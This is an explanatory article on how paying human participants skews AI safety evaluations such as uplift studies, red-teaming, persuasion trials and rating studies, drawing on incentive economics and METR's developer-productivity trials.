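# How paying participants distorts human-subject studies used in AI safety evaluation

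## How paid people are used to measure AI risk

Developers, governments and academic researchers estimate the dangers of AI models partly by watching people use them. They recruit participants, usually paid, and ask them to attempt a laboratory procedure with a chatbot's help, try to get a model to give forbidden answers, talk politics with it, or judge what it writes. Most of the models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. The results influence whether a company releases a model and what safeguards it adds. Payment makes many of these studies possible, but it also affects who takes part and how they behave, so the results can overstate or understate the risk outside the study.

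### Four kinds of study

In an uplift study, participants attempt a task with or without an AI model, and researchers compare the two groups' results. The comparison helps a developer decide how dangerous the model would be in unskilled hands and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its practice in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanied the model's release. It combines uplift trials with automated tests, expert red-teaming and outside assessments to judge, among other things, whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could not determine this with full confidence for Mythos 5.1, so it applied the protections it uses for models it treats as having this ability, including real-time monitoring and limits on access.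 It skips uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier, because the trials would be unlikely to change the assessment.

In a red-teaming exercise, participants try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden behaviour, often for hours. The weaknesses they find help the developer decide what to fix or guard against before release. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on the content or found it with an ordinary web search.

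In a persuasion trial, participants talk with an AI system or read what it has written, and researchers measure how much this changes their attitudes or choices. The results help people judge how seriously to take AI-written propaganda and manipulation. Such evidence also reaches policy documents. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, relays the finding that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing "in experimental environments".

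In a rating study, people score AI answers or choose the better of two. Developers use these ratings to judge whether a model is safe and useful enough, or to train it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers that people rated highly. The raters may be specialists. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues recount that Google asked domain experts to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions, as part of a check on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

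In practice, these kinds of study overlap, and their terms are used loosely. Anthropic's expert red-teamers gave Mythos 5.1 an "uplift" score on a scale from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). That score is an expert's opinion of how much the model helps, whereas an uplift study would include people who try the task without the model and count how many succeed.

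### Randomisation and control groups

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign some participants to use AI and the rest to a control group without it. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated and experienced might all choose AI, and their better results would be weak evidence that the model helped. With enough participants, randomisation makes the two groups similar in skill, patience and other traits, so researchers can attribute a large difference in results to the AI.

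Suppose that 20 of 100 people in the control group complete a task, and 30 of 100 people with AI do. The uplift is 10 percentage points or, as a ratio, 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which they write as

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI and H is the performance of people working without it. A value of 1 means that the AI made no difference. If nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has put a new ability within reach. The ratio needs reading beside the raw numbers. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 2 in 100 gives a ratio of 2, higher than the 1.5 above, though only one more person succeeded.

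"Without AI" can also mean several things. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Some had limited their control groups to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others had allowed them human experts or alternative software. The same model will show more uplift against a weak alternative than against a strong one. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one randomised, with between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants (median 110). Seven studies looked at worst-case misuse by an attacker.

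Randomisation makes the two groups similar to each other, but not necessarily to people outside the study. If money attracts unusually patient people, both groups will be unusually patient, so the comparison between them will be fair but will describe only patient people.

### Participants and their pay

Many participants are crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through an online platform such as Prolific. The best-known platform for two decades was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Kauffman (2026), a former worker and an organiser for a workers' group, describes it in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. "Requesters" posted surveys, data collection and AI training work in small pieces, and more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up. Pay was typically low, some people lived on it, and requesters sometimes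 rejected completed work in bulk. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the standard rule gave a requester 30 days to approve or reject a finished task, after which it was approved automatically. Crowdworkers therefore had an ongoing reason to care what requesters thought of their work.

An organic user uses an AI system for their own reasons and gets nothing from a researcher. A student who asks a chatbot about a vaccine because she is worried about it is an organic user, but if she answers the same question in a survey for two dollars, she is a paid participant.

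Participants may receive flat pay, which is a fixed or hourly sum regardless of how well they do, or performance pay, such as a bonus for each success or a prize for the best entry. Some schemes fall between the two. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an uplift study in a real laboratory, participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus "upon completion of the protocol". Such a bonus gives people a reason to finish, but not a reason to do better work.

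### Five ways payment can change a result

Selection is the gap between the people who take part, or the tasks they submit, and those the researchers want to describe. A study that pays by the hour for several weeks attracts people with weeks to spare, and someone secretly planning an attack is unlikely to apply. Selection can also occur when the recruiting criteria look strict. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 57 people who were classed as biology novices based on their own descriptions of their backgrounds. Some of them already had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, so people new to both biology and language models might get less help from the model.

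Pay also changes how hard participants try. A red-teamer paid a flat fee may stop after five prompts because a sixth earns nothing more, but the same person may try five hundred if offered $100 for each successful attack. Researchers can't tell from either number how long a determined criminal would keep going or how soon a bored teenager would give up.

Participants who are supposed to work without AI may use it anyway, which is called contamination. Someone in a control group who could win a bonus for correct answers might open a chatbot in another window, raising the control group's score. A rater with forty answers to compare might paste them into a chatbot and submit its preferences as her own. One of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected far more contamination than in a drug trial, where the control group would have trouble getting the drug. Performance pay increases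 the temptation, because the money that makes people try as hard as they would in a real situation also gives the control group a motive to cheat.

Forced exposure is contact with a message or chatbot that participants would not have chosen without pay. For example, a man who would normally close a political chatbot after one line might talk to it for ten minutes because he has to in order to be paid. If his opinion changes, the trial records an effect that the chatbot would not have had on him at home. Studies commonly use this design. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms, some participants interacted with a model before making decisions about public policy, finance or health, while the control group read static information cards. This kind of comparison can measure the effect of a conversation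 once it takes place, but not how many people would start one and stay in it without being paid.

Last, demand effects occur when participants guess what the researchers want and change their behaviour to match. For example, a woman might rate a policy 4 out of 10, discuss it with a chatbot, and then rate it 6 because she thinks the researchers want a change, even if her view of the policy hasn't changed.

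### Orne and the "good subject"

The worry about demand effects is much older than AI and is usually traced to Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who studied hypnosis. To measure how much control hypnosis added, he wanted a task that people would refuse unless hypnotised, but he had trouble finding one. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes giving people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each sheet requiring 224 additions, and telling them to continue until he returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In another version, a card told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They still tended to persist for several hours, and explained afterwards that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

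In a smaller demonstration, Orne's team asked some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They tended to ask "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically responded to the same instruction by asking "Where?"

Orne concluded that participants try to be a "good subject", someone whose behaviour helps the experiment succeed. They look for its purpose in any cue they can find, including rumours, the recruiting notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. He called the sum of these cues the demand characteristics of the experiment. Asking the same questions before and after a treatment is itself a cue, because it shows participants that some change is expected. He thought people respond to these cues largely unconsciously, and not always in ways that favour the hypothesis. When the purpose is too obvious, they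 may act against the hypothesis in an effort to be honest.

Orne acknowledged that the addition and push-up trials were informal, with three or four people per group. His better evidence comes from a sensory deprivation experiment that involved no actual deprivation. Participants sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had signed release forms and had a red panic button within reach; the other had no button and believed it was a control group. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, but only 6 of those differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient test.

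Orne listed money among the reasons people volunteer, along with course requirements and the hope of personal improvement, but he attributed the good subject's eagerness to a belief in science that students shared with the experimenter. Crowdworkers may care less about science and more about having their work approved, which could make them more obliging or merely quicker. Orne's evidence came largely from students, so it cannot show which.

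### Why researchers pay anyway

Participants give up time and sometimes have expenses, and it is fair to pay them for both. *Fair payment and just benefits to enhance diversity in clinical research* divides payment into reimbursement of expenses, compensation for time and effort, and incentives to join and finish the study. Only incentives are meant to change behaviour, but the other payments change it too, because they affect who can afford to take part. Dropping payment would therefore still leave a selected sample, with people who do not need the money replacing those who do.

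Many studies could not rely on unpaid volunteers. The laboratory novices had to complete biosafety training and a four-hour introduction to LLMs before the experiment began, and to remain available until it ended. Experts cost even more. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

Paying participants also gives researchers control over the task. A researcher can have a hundred paid people attempt the same problem with the same tools and time limit, then compare their results. Organic users ask whatever they want and leave at any time, so two of them rarely do the same thing.

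The laboratory novices consented in writing before any procedure started, and they knew that chance would decide whether they got an AI model. Consent requires open recruitment with stated terms, and people considering several weeks of laboratory work will generally expect those terms to include a wage. Payment is not strictly necessary, though, because unpaid volunteers can consent just as well.

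A study measures what people do when a researcher pays them, while a risk assessment has to predict what other people will do for their own reasons. For an uplift study, those people may be would-be weapon makers who will not answer an advertisement. For a persuasion trial, they are voters who may or may not open the chatbot, and for a rating study, they are users who want a good answer and have no quota to fill. Paskov and colleagues say of stand-ins for attackers that their "motivations, incentives, and constraints differ systematically" from those of real attackers. Adding participants does not remove a systematic difference, so a study of ten thousand paid people can give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

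## Predicting whether pay will raise or lower the measured risk

Anyone designing or reviewing a paid study can start by writing down the real-world quantity that matters for the decision and the quantity the study measures, then comparing them. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons wants to know how many more attacks will succeed each year once a model is public. An uplift study measures the share of paid novices who finish a laboratory task in a few weeks, with and without the model. The two differ in the people involved, their reasons for trying, the time they have and the task.

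*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the population, task, setting and AI system to which their findings apply. Researchers rarely explain participants' pay that carefully. In *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described what participants earned, 41 mentioned only base pay, and most gave no reason for the amount.

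Harm in the world depends on how many people try, how persistently they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks from these factors:

harm = people × attempts per person × chance of success × damage per success.

In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The numbers come largely from expert judgement. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how analysts first estimate the risk with little or no AI use and then ask experts how much AI would change each factor.

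In a paid study, the researcher usually decides how many people take part and the wage keeps them from quitting, so the study measures only their chance of success. Suppose that 100 people a year each attempt one attack and 2% succeed, making two successful attacks. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, a well-run trial will show that the rate is 1.5 times as high. But if AI also makes the attack look so feasible that 200 people try, six attacks will succeed, three times as many as before. The trial measured the success rate correctly, but the higher rate alone accounts for only one of the four extra successful attacks.

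### Ceilings and averages

A government agency may want to know the most a determined person could do with a model, while a company deciding how to protect its ordinary customers may want to know what users will do on average. Researchers need to pay participants differently to measure each.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate novices' overall success rate from two estimates. The "time-cost curve" shows a novice's chance of success for each amount of time spent on an attempt. The "willingness to pay" distribution, where payment means time, shows how long different novices would keep trying. The overall success rate is the share of novices who stop at each point multiplied by their chance of having succeeded by then, summed over all the points.

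For example, suppose 80% of would-be attackers give up after three weeks, with a 1% chance of success. Another 15% last eight weeks and have a 5% chance, and the remaining 5% last six months and have a 20% chance. The overall success rate is 0.8% + 0.75% + 1%, or 2.55%. Researchers who pay everyone to stay for eight weeks will find a rate of 5%, which overstates the average risk by about a factor of two and understates the risk from the most persistent attackers by a factor of four.

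To estimate a ceiling, researchers should pay for results, allow plenty of time and teach participants to use the model well. Clymer and colleagues want the people who test a developer's safeguards to have good incentives, comparable resources and, on average, more competence than the novice attackers they represent. Any error will then probably make the estimate too high, which is the safer mistake when deciding whether to release a model. To estimate an average, researchers need participants who can stop when they normally would without losing money. A bonus for finishing would hide the differences in persistence that the researchers want to see.

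Good pay alone does not make the measured risk an upper limit on the real risk. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published one researcher's lessons from the eight-week laboratory trial of 153 novices described earlier. He notes that the results of such a trial depend on both what the model can do and how well participants can use it. For instance, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped an AI model work out why an experiment was failing. An attacker with months to practise might discover this. The researcher says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

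### How pay affects performance

Economists have long assumed that people work harder and do better when their pay depends on performance, while psychologists have tended to think that volunteers are already motivated enough. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied performance pay. Most commonly, pay had no effect on average performance, though higher pay often reduced the variation in people's results. They chose the experiments informally and counted results without pooling them statistically, so they may have missed small effects.

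Pay improved results most on tasks where attention or diligence helps, such as memorising, clerical work and easier judgements. In one experiment, participants studied 28 checks an accountant might make when auditing a firm. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each check they remembered and could win a $5 bonus. Those on performance pay spent about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks instead of 9.8. When participants only had to recognise the checks on a list, performance pay made little difference (16.3 against 15.8), because extra effort does not help much with recognition.

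Pay also made little difference when a task was so easy that nearly everyone did well, or so hard that trying was not enough. In a few experiments it made people do worse. In one, researchers gave participants a formula that predicted with 70% accuracy which students would win honours. Participants with nothing at stake mostly used it and got 66% right, whereas those playing for 10 cents a prediction tended to rely on their own judgement and got 63%. Money also slowed people down on insight problems, in which the obvious method fails and they have to think of another.

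Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing a small performance payment changed behaviour more often than raising an existing one. But a very small payment can lower performance. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment in which 160 students at the University of Haifa took a 50-question test of reasoning and computation. Everyone received 60 shekels (about $17) for coming. Students who could earn nothing more answered 28.4 questions correctly on average, while those offered a tenth of a shekel (about 3 cents) per correct answer averaged 23.1. The average was 34.7 for those offered 1 shekel per correct answer and no higher, at 34.1, for those offered 3.

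The harm from the tiny bonus is uncertain, since a gap that large would appear about 9% of the time by chance. Gneezy and Rustichini saw a similar pattern, with similar uncertainty, among pairs of teenagers collecting for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs raised an average of 239 shekels, pairs promised 1% of what they collected raised 154, and pairs promised 10% raised 219. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that an offer of money makes people see the task as a paid job and judge whether the pay is worth the trouble.

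Most of the differences on the Haifa test came from students who barely tried. Six students with no bonus and eleven with the tiny bonus got fewer than 16 questions right, but nobody did with a bonus of 1 or 3 shekels. Without these low scorers, the average for students with no bonus rises from 28.4 to 33.1, close to the 34.7 of those offered 1 shekel. The ten best students averaged 43 with no bonus and 45.5 with 1 shekel. That difference could easily be chance, but the best students also had little room to improve on a 50-question test. Performance pay can therefore raise a group's average a good deal while hardly changing its top scores. This matters more to a researcher estimating an average than to one who looks only at the top performers.

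Who takes part can matter as much as what they earn. In a reanalysis of the Haifa scores, quoted by Decision Science News, the median students in the 1-shekel and tenth-of-a-shekel groups differed by 13 correct answers. That is the same as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles within the 1-shekel group.

Very high stakes do not necessarily produce better reasoning either. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as estimating the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Some could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than a month's income for the typical participant. Students offered $130 per correct answer spent about 40% longer on each problem, but they did significantly better only on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind, where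 the share of correct answers rose by about 10 percentage points. Researchers who tried to predict the results expected performance to improve by about a quarter. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2005), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues even found, with some exceptions, that very high rewards could lower performance.

If these findings carry over to AI studies, pay should matter most for tedious work, such as reading a long protocol, checking a chatbot's answers, trying dozens of versions of a prompt or comparing two long replies line by line. It should matter less when a participant lacks the knowledge to make progress, and it may hinder a red-teamer who needs an unusual idea.

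The effect of pay also depends on how motivated participants already are. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most such studies will use highly motivated college students. A bonus may add little to these students' effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that proper incentives "may have a dramatic effect on participant performance". The economic evidence makes a dramatic effect plausible for bored participants doing routine work, but not for keen students who are stuck.

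### Differences and ratios can move in opposite directions

Even when pay makes people try harder, its effect on uplift depends on how researchers calculate uplift. In the following invented example, better pay moves everyone from low to high effort.

| Effort | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |

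The extra effort that pay produces adds 8 percentage points to the success rate without AI and 14 to the rate with it, so uplift measured as a difference rises. But it multiplies the rate without AI by 5 and the rate with AI by only about 3.3, so uplift measured as a ratio falls.

To see when this happens, let h be the success rate without AI at low effort and a the higher rate with AI. Extra effort adds Δh to the first and Δa to the second. The difference grows if

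Δa > Δh,

but the ratio grows only if

Δa / Δh > a / h.

In the example, Δa / Δh is 1.75 and a / h is 3, so the difference rises and the ratio falls. The ratio would also rise only if more than 30% of the high-effort participants with AI succeeded. If effort helped people without AI more than people with it, both measures would fall.

The difference is more useful than the ratio for estimating harm. In 1,000 attempts, AI adds 40 successes at low effort and 100 at high effort, even though the ratio is lower at high effort. The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed without AI, because one or two extra successes in the control group can halve it.

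Published studies use both measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. One trial reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, and the study of 57 biology novices mentioned earlier reported a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. A 2024 exercise with 15 red teams instead compared average scores and found no significant difference. A reader needs both groups' success rates to predict how better pay would have changed these results.

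### When effort adds to AI help and when it replaces it

Camerer and Hogarth compare know-how to capital and effort to labour, and one can sometimes replace the other. For example, a person can find the cheapest route through a network of towns by listing every possible route, which takes patience, or by working backwards from the destination, which takes knowledge of the method.

Better pay reduces the measured uplift when participants can replace an AI model's help with their own effort. If the task is to collect facts scattered across public websites, someone with a chatbot may find them in minutes, while a poorly paid person without one gives up. A good bonus would keep the second person searching until she found them too.

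In other tasks, effort doesn't help without know-how. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) in effect tested this in *Measuring Success in Education* by paying high-school students in the United States and Shanghai for their effort on a mathematics test. Some students received 25 one-dollar bills, or the equivalent in Chinese money, and lost one for each of the 25 questions they got wrong or left blank. They learned about the money just before the test, so it could change how hard they tried but not how much they had studied.

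The 2017 working paper covers 447 students at two American schools and 280 at three schools in Shanghai; the published version adds a fourth Shanghai school. The money raised American scores by about one and a half questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations, while scores in Shanghai did not change significantly. American students answered more of the later questions and got more of their answers right, so they were not just guessing. Gneezy and colleagues estimate that a similar effect on the 2012 international PISA test would have lifted the United States from 36th to about 19th place in mathematics. If two uplift studies pay participants differently, a difference in effort can likewise look like a difference between models.

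The weakest American students also attempted more questions when paid, but their scores hardly improved, probably because they did not understand the material. The money helped students who could answer the questions but had not bothered to. If an AI model can explain what a novice does not understand, it may make the novice's effort useful where it would otherwise have been wasted. Effort would then complement AI help, so a bonus would help the group with AI more than the control group. This is an extrapolation from school mathematics, but it suggests that the effect of pay depends on whether a hard-working person without AI would eventually succeed. If so, better pay will probably narrow the difference between the groups. If not, and if people must work to apply the AI's advice, better pay will probably widen it.

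As AI models do more of the work themselves, low pay may also make a model look more helpful than it would be to a determined person. If participants can get a finished result from one request, extra effort adds little for those using AI, but it may still improve the control group's results.

### The expected bias in each kind of study

Attitudes and preferences have no correct answer, so the evidence on performance applies less directly to persuasion trials and rating studies. Camerer and Hogarth found that in such tasks, people tend to give more realistic answers, and fewer flattering or agreeable ones, when real money is at stake. In one experiment, 31% of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought one when the purchase was real. A persuasion trial that pays everyone the same and records only what they say resembles the hypothetical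 purchase, so it may overstate how much people's behaviour would change.

In a rating study, careless work makes the differences between models look smaller. Suppose one model's answers are better 70% of the time, but 30% of raters choose at random. The better model will win only 64% of comparisons (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50). Hurried raters may also miss errors in well-written answers, which will make the model seem safer than it is.

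The table assumes flat pay. All four predictions are inferences, and those for persuasion and rating are the more tentative.

| Kind of study | Real-world quantity | Expected bias | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | Percentage-point gain from AI among determined attackers | Too low, because participants try less hard than attackers | Effort can replace AI help, so a half-hearted control group makes the gain look too large |
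| Red-teaming | Failures that a determined attacker could find | Too low, because extra attempts earn nothing | Participants are more skilled, or have better access to the model, than real attackers |
| Persuasion trial | Change in opinion or behaviour among people free to ignore the AI | Too high, because participants have to pay attention | Participants skim, while real users seek out a chatbot they trust and return to it |
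| Rating study | Harm from flawed answers to people who rely on them | Too low, because hurried raters miss flaws | Raters think the researchers want problems and flag harmless answers |

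## Recruiting: who accepts the money and who stays away

People invited to join a study weigh the pay against the burden of taking part, which includes time, boredom and the nuisance of recording their work. In a trial of AI, it may also include working without a tool they like. If the burden is unrelated to what the study measures, losing the people who find it too great may do little harm. In AI trials the two are often related, because giving up AI is the greatest burden for the people who benefit most from it.

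Take an invented trial that lets software developers use AI for half of their working hours and forbids it for the other half. Suppose the paperwork and recording are a nuisance worth h dollars an hour to them, and each hour without AI costs them b dollars. A developer will accept pay of p dollars an hour only if

p > h + b/2.

If h is $20, an offer of $150 an hour is enough for developers whose b is below $260, but $50 is enough only if b is below $60. The trial that pays $50 loses the developers who benefit most from AI, so it will probably underestimate the benefit.

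Participants who choose their own tasks make a similar calculation when they decide which tasks to submit and, later, whether to finish them. METR studies developers' productivity because faster programming could speed up AI research, and it ran into all of these problems in two trials.

### The trial at $150 an hour

The early trial ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers through its professional networks and by approaching active contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

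Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each job took.

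Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

The size of the slowdown depends somewhat on the calculation. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the coin flips happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI, and the 19% figure adjusts for that. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data and got 19% or 24%, depending on how he defined the average effect. Since nobody did the same task both ways, he could say only that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

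This trial already had selection effects. The two-hour limit excluded large undivided jobs, and developers said their tasks were typical but on the short side. The developers were also experts on old, complicated projects, where Becker and colleagues think AI was less useful. But few of them seem to have avoided tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and $150 an hour gave them a good reason to accept random assignment.

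### The trial at $50 an hour

METR began another trial in August 2025. By then, many developers were using agents, AI tools such as Claude Code and Codex that can do a programming job largely on their own. METR (2026) reports paying 57 developers $50 an hour. Ten had taken part in the original trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomly chose which ones they could do with AI.

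| Trial and developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

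METR considers the later data unreliable for measuring how much AI was helping. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

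At an hourly wage, this developer would have earned $1,000 for the slow version of the job instead of $100, but that evidently did not make up for 18 more hours of work. Hourly pay compensates participants for their time, but it may not compensate them for the frustration of doing work a machine could have done, or for delaying their other work.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Abandoning tasks because of the coin flip makes the comparison unfair, while refusals and withheld tasks only make it narrower.

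Suppose ten tasks would take an average of 1.8 hours with AI. Without it, eight would take 2 hours each and two would take 10 hours each, for an average of 3.6 hours, so AI halves the time. But if developers without AI abandon the two long tasks, their average falls to 2 hours, and AI seems to save only 10%.

### Why the two trials do not show the effect of pay

Pay fell by two-thirds between the trials, and METR thinks the lower rate probably helped drive away AI enthusiasts. Based on interviews and surveys, however, it mainly blames developers' higher expectations of AI. The results cannot separate these causes because pay, tools and most of the participants changed together. Even for the 10 returning developers, both pay and tools changed. The new and returning developers received the same pay in the same period, but they worked on different projects and their intervals overlap widely.

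The results might also have differed even if METR had changed nothing. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the early trial, estimates that repeat trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, if its effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, the early result leaves a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed such developers down on average, which is much weaker evidence of a slowdown than the headline figure suggests.

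To learn how pay affects recruitment, METR would have had to offer similar developers different, randomly assigned rates in the same months, then compare who accepted and which tasks they submitted.

### How much the missing tasks could matter

METR believes that its later estimates are probably too low, since they leave out people and tasks with high expected benefits. A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers withheld 30% of their tasks, that AI would have cut the time for those by 50%, and that it cut the time for the rest by 4%, as METR estimated for new recruits. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the true average cut is

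0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 4% = 17.8%,

or about 18%, more than four times the measured figure. If the withheld tasks would take twice as long as the others without AI, they count for more of the total time and the average cut rises to about 25%.

However, METR's survey measured the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a tenth of their tasks, only about 4% of all tasks would be missing, and the true cut would be about 6%. The table below gives the true average cut under different assumptions, again with a 4% cut for the submitted tasks.

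| Share of tasks withheld | AI cuts their time by 20% | by 50% | by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 30% | 9% | 18% | 30% |

The developer quoted above expected a cut of 90% on the jobs he or she avoided. But developers' expectations are not a good guide. In the early trial, developers were wrong by about 40 percentage points and did not notice even after doing the work. So the tasks people hold back because they expect AI to help most may not be the ones where it does.

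The later data allow a partial check, because developers again made forecasts before each coin flip. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates that AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The forecasts therefore seem somewhat informative, though TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one that made the gap large. TFD also made a rough adjustment for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains. This raised the estimated overall time saving from 6% to 20%, but TFD chose the assumptions to give a high figure. The adjustment shows how far selection might plausibly move the result, without measuring its actual effect.

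### Paying more or changing the design

Raising pay can reduce selection because fewer people refuse. METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials, possibly at higher rates. The pay needed may keep rising, because working without AI takes more extra effort as AI improves.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median respondent said they would give up 29%. METR calls this weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, an AI model had estimated the salaries, and employers receive much of the value of what AI helps their staff produce. Answers also varied widely, and some people said they would give up more than their whole salary. A trial that asked people to go without AI and paid everyone the same rate would lose these people first. METR proposes that a future survey actually take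 away some respondents' AI access for a month, so that the question is no longer hypothetical.

Researchers can also choose the tasks, so that participants can't withhold any. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, everyone spent eight hours trying to make the same AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

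Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers had given for refusing. But the pilot measured only how much better one model is than another on one task. An AI developer deciding whether to release a new model may need that comparison if people already have the older one. Measuring the total effect of AI still requires a group that works without it.

METR has also considered letting each participant use AI for either all of their tasks or none. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part. The trial would also need more participants to detect the same effect.

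### Crowdworkers and volunteers

Persuasion trials and rating studies usually need hundreds or thousands of people with no special skills, so researchers turn to crowdworkers. Recruitment can take hours instead of months, but the sample includes only people who have registered with the platform, are free at the time and think the task is worth the money. A low fee for a long task skews the sample towards people with few better ways to earn.

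Crowdworkers are often experienced participants. Someone who has completed hundreds of surveys may recognise a standard reasoning puzzle, spot a question meant to catch careless readers, and have rated chatbots many times before. They may work faster and follow instructions better than an ordinary user, and may be harder to surprise with a persuasive argument. In the United States, crowdworkers have also tended to be younger and better educated than the general population. Researchers can set quotas for age or sex, but the people over 65 they recruit will still be people who do paid online studies, and may differ from others their age.

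Changing platforms can make two trials hard to compare, as with METR's. A researcher who ran a persuasion trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2024 cannot repeat it there, because the platform has closed. If a new trial on Prolific finds a larger effect, the cause could be a better model, different people or different pay.

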